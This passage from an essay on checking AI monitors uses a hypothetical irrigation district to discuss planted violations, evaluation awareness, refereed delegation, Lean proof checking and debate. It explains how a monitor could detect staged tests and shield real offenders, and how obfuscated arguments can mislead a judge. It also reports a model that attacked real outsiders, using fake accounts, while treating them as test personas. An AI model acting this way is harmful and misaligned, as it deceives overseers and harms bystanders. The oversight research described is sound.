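A good score would be little evidence of how well an auditor had handled the questions that nobody checked. Gujarat's audit firms were more honest at the reformed plants than at the others, so an auditor who was always right about the canal gauges might still approve the AI's drought decisions without reading them. The federation could have a second team redo a random fifth of all the audit work, including the audits of these decisions, without seeing the first team's conclusions. Households would know that a decision was doubtful if the teams disagreed about it. Agreement could mean that both teams were right, or that the AI had given both the same persuasive but false explanation.

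## Testing a monitor with planted violations

A second team of auditors may need checking too, and so may whoever checks them. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem about husbands who put their wives under guard but couldn't trust the guards. If every guard needs a guard, the chain seems to have no end. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) conceded that an infinite supply of guards "is not usually available", but he thought that in practice the chain often stops after a few links.

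### Where the chain can stop

Some rules need no guard, such as those at car parks where spikes slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Other rules survive because some guards are honest by conviction and have enough power or respect to keep the guards below them in line. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors" and thought they existed but were perhaps rare. Voters can do the same job out of self-interest by voting out supervisors who let corrupt guards carry on. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with guard 1 watching both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watching guard 1, and guard 3 watching guard 2.

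In Valencia, the ditch-riders watched the farmers, and the farmers watched the ditch-riders and elected their boss, so the arrangement was close to a circle. Such a circle works only if watching a guard makes him truthful. The households in the irrigation district can vote on their AI, but they see so little of what it does that it could be dishonest with little risk to itself.

One of Hurwicz's examples relies on neither honest guards nor elections. The members of an agency were taking bribes and giving a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and helped the officials' careers. People who stage an offence know in advance what an honest guard would report, so they don't have to understand how the guard works or repeat its measurements as the engineers in Gujarat did. This makes a sting attractive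 to a community that can't inspect its monitor.

### Rahman's contract

The economist Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, showed how to make a monitor's ordinary pay depend on planted violations. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. She is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will make whichever report earns the bonus without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has to count the money to find out which kind of night it is.

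The general version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The employer usually tells Friday to work, but occasionally secretly tells him to shirk. Robinson knows that this happens but not when. If he watches Friday, he can deduce the instruction. The employer pays Robinson only when his report matches the instruction, and pays Friday only for work that Robinson confirms.

Tests like this are common. Rahman mentions airport authorities that superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

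Suppose that checking a case takes the monitor one unit of effort, that the employer plants a violation in 2 per cent of cases, and that the rest are clean. A monitor that calls every case clean without checking is wrong only about the plants. Checking every case would change its report in only one case out of 50, so checking is worthwhile only if the reward for catching a plant is worth more than 50 units of effort. At exactly 50, the monitor does equally well whether it checks or not.

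That reward creates another way to cheat, because a monitor that reports everyone catches every plant without checking anything. The employer must therefore also reward the monitor for each clean case it calls clean, and withhold that reward if it reports a violation. By the same arithmetic, this reward must be more than 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The table gives averages per case, using a reward of 60 for catching a plant and 1.10 for calling a clean case clean.

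| What the monitor does | Earned on plants | Earned on clean cases | Cost of checking | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks every case and reports truthfully | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Never checks and calls every case clean | 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Never checks and reports everyone | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

If the employer paid nothing for clean cases, the monitor that reported everyone would still earn 1.20 and the honest one only 0.20.

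An employer who looks only at her own instructions will count real violations as clean, because she didn't plant them. Suppose that in one week the irrigation district plants 20 violations among its 1,000 households, and another 40 households take too much water on their own. When the AI finds an overdraw, there is a one in three chance that the district planted it. Reporting it earns 20 on average, a third of 60, while keeping quiet earns about 0.73, two-thirds of 1.10. So the AI does best by reporting every overdraw it finds, but only because it can't tell which ones the district planted. If it could, it would earn the most by reporting only the 20 planted violations.

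### Virtual enforcement

Ideally, Friday would always work and Robinson would never have to watch him. No contract can achieve exactly this, because Friday will shirk if Robinson never watches, and Robinson could report work without looking if Friday always worked. But an employer can come as close as she likes by planting violations less often, having Robinson watch less often, and raising the rewards to match. Rahman calls this "virtual enforcement". The reward for catching a planted violation must exceed 50 if she plants them in 2 per cent of cases, and 1,000 if she plants them in 0.1 per cent. The average payment per case stays about the same because she pays the larger reward less often. In practice, she is limited by the largest sum she can credibly promise.

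Rahman also worked out when such a contract exists. An employer can virtually enforce an outcome, whatever the people involved prefer, exactly when every way of disobeying would change the pattern of reports in at least one situation she could arrange. She can use different situations to catch different kinds of disobedience. If Robinson dozes and always reports work, she can catch him by telling Friday to shirk, and if he always reports shirking instead, by telling Friday to work.

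This condition covers departures from the outcome the employer wants, but she need not be able to detect every way a monitor might depart from his duties. Rahman's answer to the regress depends on this difference. If a departure by Robinson changes the reports, the employer can discourage it by withholding his pay. If it never changes the reports, whatever Friday does, then Robinson is still catching Friday and the departure is harmless. For example, he might count the logs Friday has cut instead of watching him cut them. In an early draft, Rahman concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

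The argument assumes that what Robinson sees depends only on what Friday does, so Friday's shirking looks the same whether he was told to shirk or chose to. An AI monitor that could tell the difference could report every staged theft and ignore the real ones. Planted violations would not reveal this behavior, which would be quite harmful.

### Staging thefts on the canal

Each week, the district could draw 20 households by lot and send each a sealed letter telling it to take more than its share. This would show how often the AI overlooks an offender. The test would take no expertise, because the district would have arranged the thefts and would already know the right answers. ClueBot NG's operators needed people to label their test cases. If the AI reported 194 of 200 planted thefts over ten weeks, it would be missing about 3 per cent of thefts like those.

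Households could stage some of the hard cases too. One could pump a shallow well on instruction, or five could each take too much water by less than their meters' margin of error. The district would learn how often the AI catches such schemes, though a real accusation of that kind might still be impossible to verify. But households can stage only the schemes they think of, and a staged theft shows little about how well the AI shares out water in a drought.

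The canal loses the water, just as Rahman's employer loses Friday's work, unless the household can store the water and pump it back. If the AI reports everything it should, the weekly list will show 60 breaches instead of 40. The higher count could discourage people who keep to their shares because others do, so the district should reveal at the end of the season which thefts it staged.

The method depends on the district knowing whether each planted violation took place. A household might ignore its letter, and an AI that correctly reported nothing would then appear to have missed a theft. A second meter on the gate would show whether the theft happened.

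The monitor also has to care about the reward. The money would go to the AI's supplier, unless the district found something the AI itself would mind losing. But the easiest way for the supplier to raise the AI's score may be to train it to recognise planted violations, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise emissions tests.

The monitor also must not know which cases are plants. Rahman admits that his contracts are vulnerable if Friday, the worker, tells Robinson, the monitor, his instructions, and says it is impossible to stop Robinson from buying them. Similarly, a household in the district could sell its letter to the supplier.

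### When the monitor recognises a plant

Even if every household keeps its secret, the AI may be able to recognize a planted violation from the readings. Real thieves probably steal more in dry weeks and try to hide it, while households chosen by lot may not need the water. Suppose the AI looks quickly at each case, marks those that seem staged, and checks only those. Suppose also that it wrongly marks 5 per cent of ordinary cases. The table covers 10,000 cases, of which the district planted 200, and shows how large the reward for catching a planted violation must be to make the AI check the unmarked cases too.

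| Plants the AI recognises | Plants among the unmarked cases | Reward must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (no better than guessing) | 190 of 9,500 | 50 |
| 50% | 100 of 9,410 | 94 |
| 75% | 50 of 9,360 | 187 |
| 90% | 20 of 9,330 | 467 |
| 99% | 2 of 9,312 | 4,656 |
| 100% | 0 of 9,310 | No reward is enough |

The AI's score would hide the problem. If it recognises 90 per cent of the 200 plants and checks only the cases it marks as likely plants, it catches 180 of them. If the other cases include 400 real thefts that look no more staged than the rest, it checks only 20 of those. The district would believe that its monitor catches 90 per cent of thefts, when it catches only 5 per cent of the real ones.

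A superintelligence might be able to check every case with almost no effort and still want to protect somebody. Suppose it gains 5 points by staying silent about a real theft by a household it favours, but loses 60 if the theft was planted. If a third of the thefts it sees are planted, staying silent loses it 20 points on average and gains it about 3, so it reports them all. If it recognises plants so well that only one in 100 of the thefts it takes for real is planted, staying silent about those loses it 0.6 points on average and gains it about 5, so it lets them pass.

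### How well current models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of AI systems being tested from 333 transcripts of AI systems in real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

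Needham and colleagues (2025) earlier tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best score in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI acts as an agent, which are closer to running a canal. The models in both studies are now some way behind the best models.

We can roughly convert these scores to the table's terms by assuming that a model's ratings of tests and of real cases form two bell curves of equal width. A score of 0.89 then means that the model can recognise about 54 per cent of tests while wrongly marking 5 per cent of real cases as tests, and a score of 0.95 means that it can recognise about 75 per cent. At that level of recognition, planted violations would still be useful, but the district would need two to four times as many. A real household opening a real gate may be harder to recognise as a test than a benchmark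 question, though a superintelligence would presumably be better at it than any of these models.

Li and colleagues note that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so its written reasoning gives testers only a lower bound on its awareness. Small leaks of information can also help a model recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI described an AI agent it had run in a sandbox. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In the same way, an AI in the district might work out who was sending the letters.

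### An AI that mistook real people for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined a July hacking exercise in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, all with the usual cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

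*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers took the model's summary of its own work, added facts suggesting that the target was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

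The model often gave bad reasons for thinking that the target was simulated. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found pointed towards a simulation, which would excuse the attack. In the district, where everyone would know that some thefts were staged, an AI could persuade itself just as easily that a household wasn't really at risk, and shut the household's gate in a week when the crops couldn't survive it.

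Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The gap between what they said and did depended partly on the question. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that the study covered only cybersecurity exercises. Still, the results are a good reason to stage thefts instead of asking the AI whether it would report them.

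Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or through awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too well for the results to be trusted. But recognising a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. In September, AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

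Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model states that it suspects a simulation. The district could therefore count every planted theft the AI misses as if it were a real one, whatever explanation the AI gives. A planted theft that the AI catches is weaker evidence, because the AI may have recognised it as a test.

### Thefts that come to light later

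The best way around this problem is to judge the monitor on real cases whose truth emerges later. Suppose the district drains its canal every January for repairs, and workers find 20 hidden pipes through which households stole water during the summer. The district can then check whether the AI reported those households at the time. Because the thefts were real, the AI could not have recognised them as staged.

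The pipes would also show whether the planted violations were a fair test. If the AI caught 190 of 200 planted violations but only 12 of the 20 households with pipes, it may have been recognising which violations were planted. Hidden pipes may also be harder to detect than an open gate. The district could test this by having some households lay hidden pipes on instruction the following summer. If the AI caught nearly all of those and still missed the real ones, it would be more likely that it was recognising the planted violations.

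A capable AI may be able to predict which thefts will never be discovered. It could then report every household that steals through a pipe and ignore those that steal in ways no repair crew will find. To prevent this, the district could wait for the AI's weekly report and then randomly choose a few households to investigate thoroughly, including some that the AI had cleared. The AI couldn't know in advance which households would be chosen, though it might still know what the investigators were capable of finding.

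The main drawback is delay. If 40 households overdraw each week of a 30-week season and the AI starts shielding one in ten, it will have let 120 thefts pass before the workers drain the canal. Even then, 20 pipes are a small sample. If the AI shields a tenth of the households with pipes, there is about a 12 per cent chance that none of the 20 pipes belongs to a household it shields, and the district would have to wait another year for more evidence. The district could hold back part of the supplier's fee until January, so that the supplier would still lose money if the shielding were discovered late.

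By January, the supplier may also have replaced the AI with a newer model, and the record would then describe a monitor that no longer controls the gates. The district could insist on keeping the same model for a whole season, but it would then miss any improvements, including better detection of theft.

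## Checking a stronger computer with a weak referee

Waiting until January to judge the AI is slow, but an AI can sometimes back a claim with a proof that a much weaker machine can check immediately. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of scientific papers had relied on.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of conditions that each mention up to three of them, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods cut this to 2^(ε*n*) for some fraction ε, and the hypothesis was that nobody could make ε as small as they liked. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the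 exponent of the new algorithms as a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). Divided by *n*, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any ε, the algorithms beat 2^(ε*n*) on large enough puzzles.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Lean is a computer language for mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each inference follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel could never have found the proof, but its check lets people rely on the theorem without following the argument. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, still said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that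 he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could describe their thought process.

The kernel's check establishes only the exact statement in the Lean file. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than the written paper, though still fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean translation. The chatbot returned a valid proof that corrected the error, so the successful check was no evidence that the original argument was sound. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hansen still thinks the Lean code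 solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So anyone relying on a Lean proof should read the formal statement of the theorem closely, but they don't have to believe the AI's explanation of why it is true.

A true theorem may also be less useful than it sounds. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods. Even with Majdoddin's improvements and only one condition per switch, the puzzle would need about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

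The kernel has to be correct, and a superintelligence trying to get a false claim accepted could look for flaws in it. Lean (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. In September, Lean fixed three more flaws of this type that testers had found using AI. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share the July bug, so running two checkers is safer than running one. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate flaw in nanoda.

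In the irrigation district, the AI could prove that a water rota never has more than 12 gates open at once and gives every household its share. It might also prove that no other rota that follows those rules wastes less water. It couldn't prove in this way that a household stole water, because that depends on what happened at the canal.

### Finding one wrong step in a billion

Much of a monitor's work is calculation. Each week the AI's supplier runs a program on the meter readings and publishes a list of gates to close, and the households want to know whether the program really produced that list. Cryptographers can also prove this, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

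A method called refereed delegation needs less computation. Two parties run the same program, and a referee settles any disagreement. The referee can be a very weak computer because it has to redo only one step. In the example below, two parties add up eight meter readings and get different totals.

| Gate | Reading | A's running total | B's running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
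| 2 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 9 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 14 | 42 | 32 |
| 5 | 6 | 48 | 38 |
| 6 | 11 | 59 | 49 |
| 7 | 8 | 67 | 57 |
| 8 | 10 | 77 | 67 |

The referee first asks both parties for their total after gate 4. The totals differ, so at least one party made a mistake in the first four additions. Their totals after gates 2 and 3 agree, so the disagreement comes from gate 4, which adds 14 to 28. The referee does this addition itself and gets 42, so B is wrong.

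Each question halves the stretch of work in dispute. A program of 2^30 steps, about a billion, therefore takes 30 questions. The first ten reduce the dispute to about a million steps, the next ten to 1,024 and the last ten to one. A program a thousand times longer would need only about ten more.

In a real program, the parties have to compare everything in the computer's memory at a given step, which may be many gigabytes, so they send the referee a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two different sets of data with the same fingerprint.

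The parties also have to commit to their records before the questions begin, or a cheat could adjust its answers as it goes. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, describe how to do this with a Merkle tree. Each party splits its record into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it sends to the referee. To show later that a block was in the record, the party supplies the block and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a billion blocks, that means about 30 hashes, so the referee never needs to store the record.

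### Why one honest party is enough

If A is honest, every state it reports is correct. The search ends at a step where A and B agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The state before it must be correct, because A reported it too, so when the referee redoes the step, it gets A's result. B can choose where to insert its error, but it can't get from a correct start to a wrong answer without making one. Being far more intelligent than the referee doesn't help B, because the referee can do the calculation that settles the dispute.

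The guarantee also holds when honest parties are outnumbered. If nine out of ten parties tell the same lie, they would win a majority vote, but the referee will side with the honest tenth. The guarantee does require at least one honest party. If all ten tell the same lie, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. If they tell ten different lies, the referee rejects nine and accepts the last.

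Kong and colleagues try to secure honesty through payments instead of assuming it. Suppose running the program costs each party 5. The referee pays each party 10 if their answers match. If the answers differ, it pays the winner of the dispute 100 and the loser nothing. Two parties that agree to submit the same made-up answer keep 10 each, compared with 5 each for honest work. But either could secretly run the program, submit the true answer and keep 95. Kong and colleagues prove that such payments can make honest work the only stable outcome, in which case the referee only has to compare answers.

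The proof assumes that the parties can't bind themselves to share the reward afterwards. Two computers owned by the same supplier violate this assumption, because both payments go into one account. Money may also not work if the second party is an AI that sides with the monitor for reasons of its own.

### Verde and the cost of running everything twice

Arun and colleagues, mostly at the company Gensyn, adapted refereed delegation to machine learning. Hashing the full state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after each of a million training steps. In their system, Verde, each party instead saves a limited number of checkpoints and sends all their hashes at once. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the parties rerun only the steps between that checkpoint and the one before it, saving checkpoints closer together.

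With 100 checkpoints per round, the parties narrow the search from a million training steps to 10,000, then to 100, then to one. This takes three rounds instead of 20, and they repeat about 1 per cent of the training. Saving 20 checkpoints at a time would need less storage, but they would have to repeat about 5 per cent.

One training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to rerun, so Verde also searches within the step for the first operation on which the parties differ, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed design of the model. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee traces where those came from. The referee has to run the operation itself only when the parties report different outputs from the same inputs, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing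 power needed to run the model.

All of this assumes that honest parties get identical results, which they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different graphics chips split up long sums in different ways, so an honest party could lose a dispute just because it used a different chip.

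To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library called RepOps, which fixes the order of operations wherever the order affects the result. The chips can then do less of the work in parallel, which slows them down. The table shows how much longer the models took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Model | Chip | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
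| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two parties must each do the work, so the total computing time is double these times. For the 1-billion-parameter model on the A100, the total is about 3.2 times that of one ordinary run. The worst case in the table is about 9.5 times, still far less than 10,000.

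These are small models by current standards. RepOps also worked only when each party used a single chip and stored numbers at 32-bit precision, whereas large models run across many chips, often at lower precision. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would extend to many chips, which the most capable AI monitors would need, but they left that for later work.

### Choosing between two black boxes

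Even a perfect rerun shows only that a program ran correctly, and the program may be a bad one. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, use two rival parties to find out which of two models is more accurate when nobody can see inside either. In their example, a researcher wants to compare two AI models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, she may have to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. She needs to do this only once if she has help from two parties who can find out the right answers, at least one of whom is honest.

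In the simplest version, the referee draws a random sample of cases and asks both parties what each model predicts and what the truth is. When they give the same answer, she accepts it, since one of them is honest. If they disagree, she checks one disputed answer herself. This shows her which party is lying, and she believes the other about the remaining disputed answers.

A small random sample isn't enough to compare two very accurate models. If one is wrong once in a million cases and the other twice, a sample of a thousand will probably contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the parties help the researcher draw a random sample from only the cases on which the models disagree, in a way that a dishonest party can't distort. When answers are simply right or wrong and all cases are equally likely, the model she picks will very probably have an error rate at most 1 + ε times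 that of the better one. She can make ε as small as she likes by drawing a larger sample. In the example above, setting ε to 0.1 would very probably give her a model that is wrong at most 1.1 times per million cases. For other measures of error and uneven mixtures of cases, the factor is 3 + ε. With only one party to help, she would have to check almost every case herself to do comparably well.

The two parties do most of the work. If they know nothing about the models beforehand, they may have to examine every possible case. Canetti and colleagues argue that no general method can avoid this, even if everyone can read the models' code, because a fast method would also solve problems such as 3-SAT quickly. The October refutation shows that 3-SAT is slightly easier than they assumed, but the new algorithms are still far too slow to overturn their argument. Brunner and colleagues show that many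 other results built on the hypothesis also still hold, with slightly weaker numbers.

The district could use this method when two suppliers compete for its contract. If their AIs disagree about 100 wells, both suppliers could investigate all 100 at their own expense, and the district would need to investigate only one. But the method assumes that the truth is clear to anyone who looks. Hydrologists sometimes make honest mistakes, and if the district picked a well where the honest supplier had made one, it would believe the dishonest supplier about every other disputed well. The district might also learn only which of two bad monitors was less bad.

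### What the households could establish

Refereed delegation suits the weekly list of closures. The supplier runs the program the households voted for, and a neighbouring district runs the same program on the same readings. If the supplier leaves a favoured household off the list, the neighbour's list will include it, and a laptop can find the false step in the supplier's computation. Each household can also check that its reading went into the calculation unaltered. The district publishes the top hash of a Merkle tree of all 1,000 readings, and a household needs only ten more hashes to confirm that its reading is in the tree.

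None of this shows that the readings are true or that the program is fair. If someone has tampered with a meter so that it shows 20 units instead of 30, both computers will make the same mistake and the referee will have no disagreement to settle. Two departments running Australia's income averaging would likewise have agreed on every unlawful debt, and a hidden backdoor in the AI would work identically on both computers. Whether onions should get water before potatoes can't be settled by redoing a step of the computation, so a human judge would have to hear arguments from both sides and decide.

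The program also has to stay fixed while the parties run it. An AI that keeps learning or looks up weather forecasts during the week will give different results on a second run unless the supplier records every change and input. The district could allow updates only between weekly runs. It would also need to check the gates against the published list, because a supplier could calculate the right list and then close different gates.

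Finally, the commitments must be impossible to forge. If a cheat could find two records with the same hash, it could commit to one and show the referee whichever suited it. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. They didn't name the algorithms or indicate that hash functions were among them. The district could guard against the unexpected failure of one hash function by hashing every record with two unrelated ones, so that a cheat would need two records whose hashes matched under both.

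## Debate between rival AIs before a human judge

Some of the district's disputes have no step that a program could rerun. Suppose the AI accuses a household of overdrawing the aquifer, the water-bearing rock that the district's wells tap. Its case rests on geology, weather and other people's pumps, and a farmer judging the case will know far less about these than the AI does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to help such a judge. Two AIs defend opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave more true, useful information. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

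"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, flights and the weather in February, but the debate follows a single line of objections until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. An AI that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has given up its own answer.

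Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think needs testing. They intended debate mainly for training. People would judge debates until the AIs learned that honesty wins, and the trained AI could then answer questions without debating. The district would instead hold a debate whenever a household contested an accusation, so it would need the right verdict in each case, not just good behaviour on average.

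### From an aquifer to one meter

Suppose the aquifer lost 15,000 units of water over a season. The monitor attributes 12,800 units to the 256 metered wells and 1,800 to natural seepage, which leaves 400 units missing. Most of the missing water lay under one household's land, so the monitor accuses that household of pumping past its meter. A rival auditor, an AI from another supplier, argues that the metered wells pumped 13,200 units and that nothing is missing.

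The monitor must now give a separate total for each half of the wells. The auditor picks the half it disputes, the monitor divides that half, and after eight divisions one well is left. The monitor's figure for this well is 50 units and the auditor's is 450. A farmer walks over and reads the meter. If it shows 450, the case against the household fails.

The referee in the previous section searched a computation in the same way, but here the last step is to look at something in the world. The farmers never have to add up 256 readings or learn how aquifers work. The monitor also gives them its reasons in front of an opponent that can follow those reasons, which the district's weekly hearing could not otherwise provide. But the farmers hear only about what the AIs dispute, so a wrong figure for seepage never comes up if both AIs accept it.

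The final piece of evidence also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. If the only record of the well's reading is a file the monitor controls, the farmers still have only the word of two AIs.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see just a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits without a debate, and 88.9 per cent when two AIs arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

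### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in a class called PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from optimal debate. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If a question with *n* parts takes *n*² steps, 100 parts take 10,000 steps, whereas a method that takes 2^*n* steps would need about 10^30.

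PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A program can work through the enormous number of possible games by storing only one at a time and reusing the same memory for the next.

Each extra turn in a debate lets the judge settle harder questions. Alone, the judge can answer only what it can work out in polynomial time. If one AI can show it a solution, the judge can also confirm the answer to a puzzle such as 3-SAT, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second AI can object, the judge can decide whether any plan survives every objection. A third turn adds replies to the objections, and so on. Any PSPACE question can be written as such a chain, with a polynomial number of turns. The side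 that is right always has a winning move, so the judge needs to check only how the chain ends. Similarly, a beginner who watches two perfect players finish a game of Go can count the score without understanding the moves.

The judge does not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the result of every step of a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit.

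These results assume a judge that never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the mathematics an analogy for debates judged by people.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a superintelligence would have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit an honest opponent's limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judge. They found that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they called these "obfuscated arguments".

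RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking a number *X* and making two claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to find a factor to know which, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

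Suppose the monitor defends a false accusation with a model that divides the aquifer into 1,024 blocks of rock. The model has the wrong figure for how easily water flows through one block, and neither AI knows which one. The auditor can tell from experience with thousands of aquifers that the conclusion is wrong, but it can't turn that experience into an argument the farmers could follow. The debate halves the model ten times to reach a single block, and each time the auditor has to guess which half contains the error, so it has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the right block. If any guess is wrong, the debate ends at a correct figure and the monitor wins.

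The farmers can't protect themselves by rejecting all long arguments, because an honest monitor may need one too. If it gave one, a dishonest auditor could insist that there must be an error somewhere in it. The farmers would struggle to check this claim by sampling blocks, because nearly every block would be right even if the monitor were dishonest. If they checked 50 of the 1,024 blocks at random, they would miss a single error 95 per cent of the time.

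Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. The debater supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and continues until it is either defending something true or has assumed enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

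*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out in full an argument that a person could check, so they lose much of the benefit of examining only the disputed part.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

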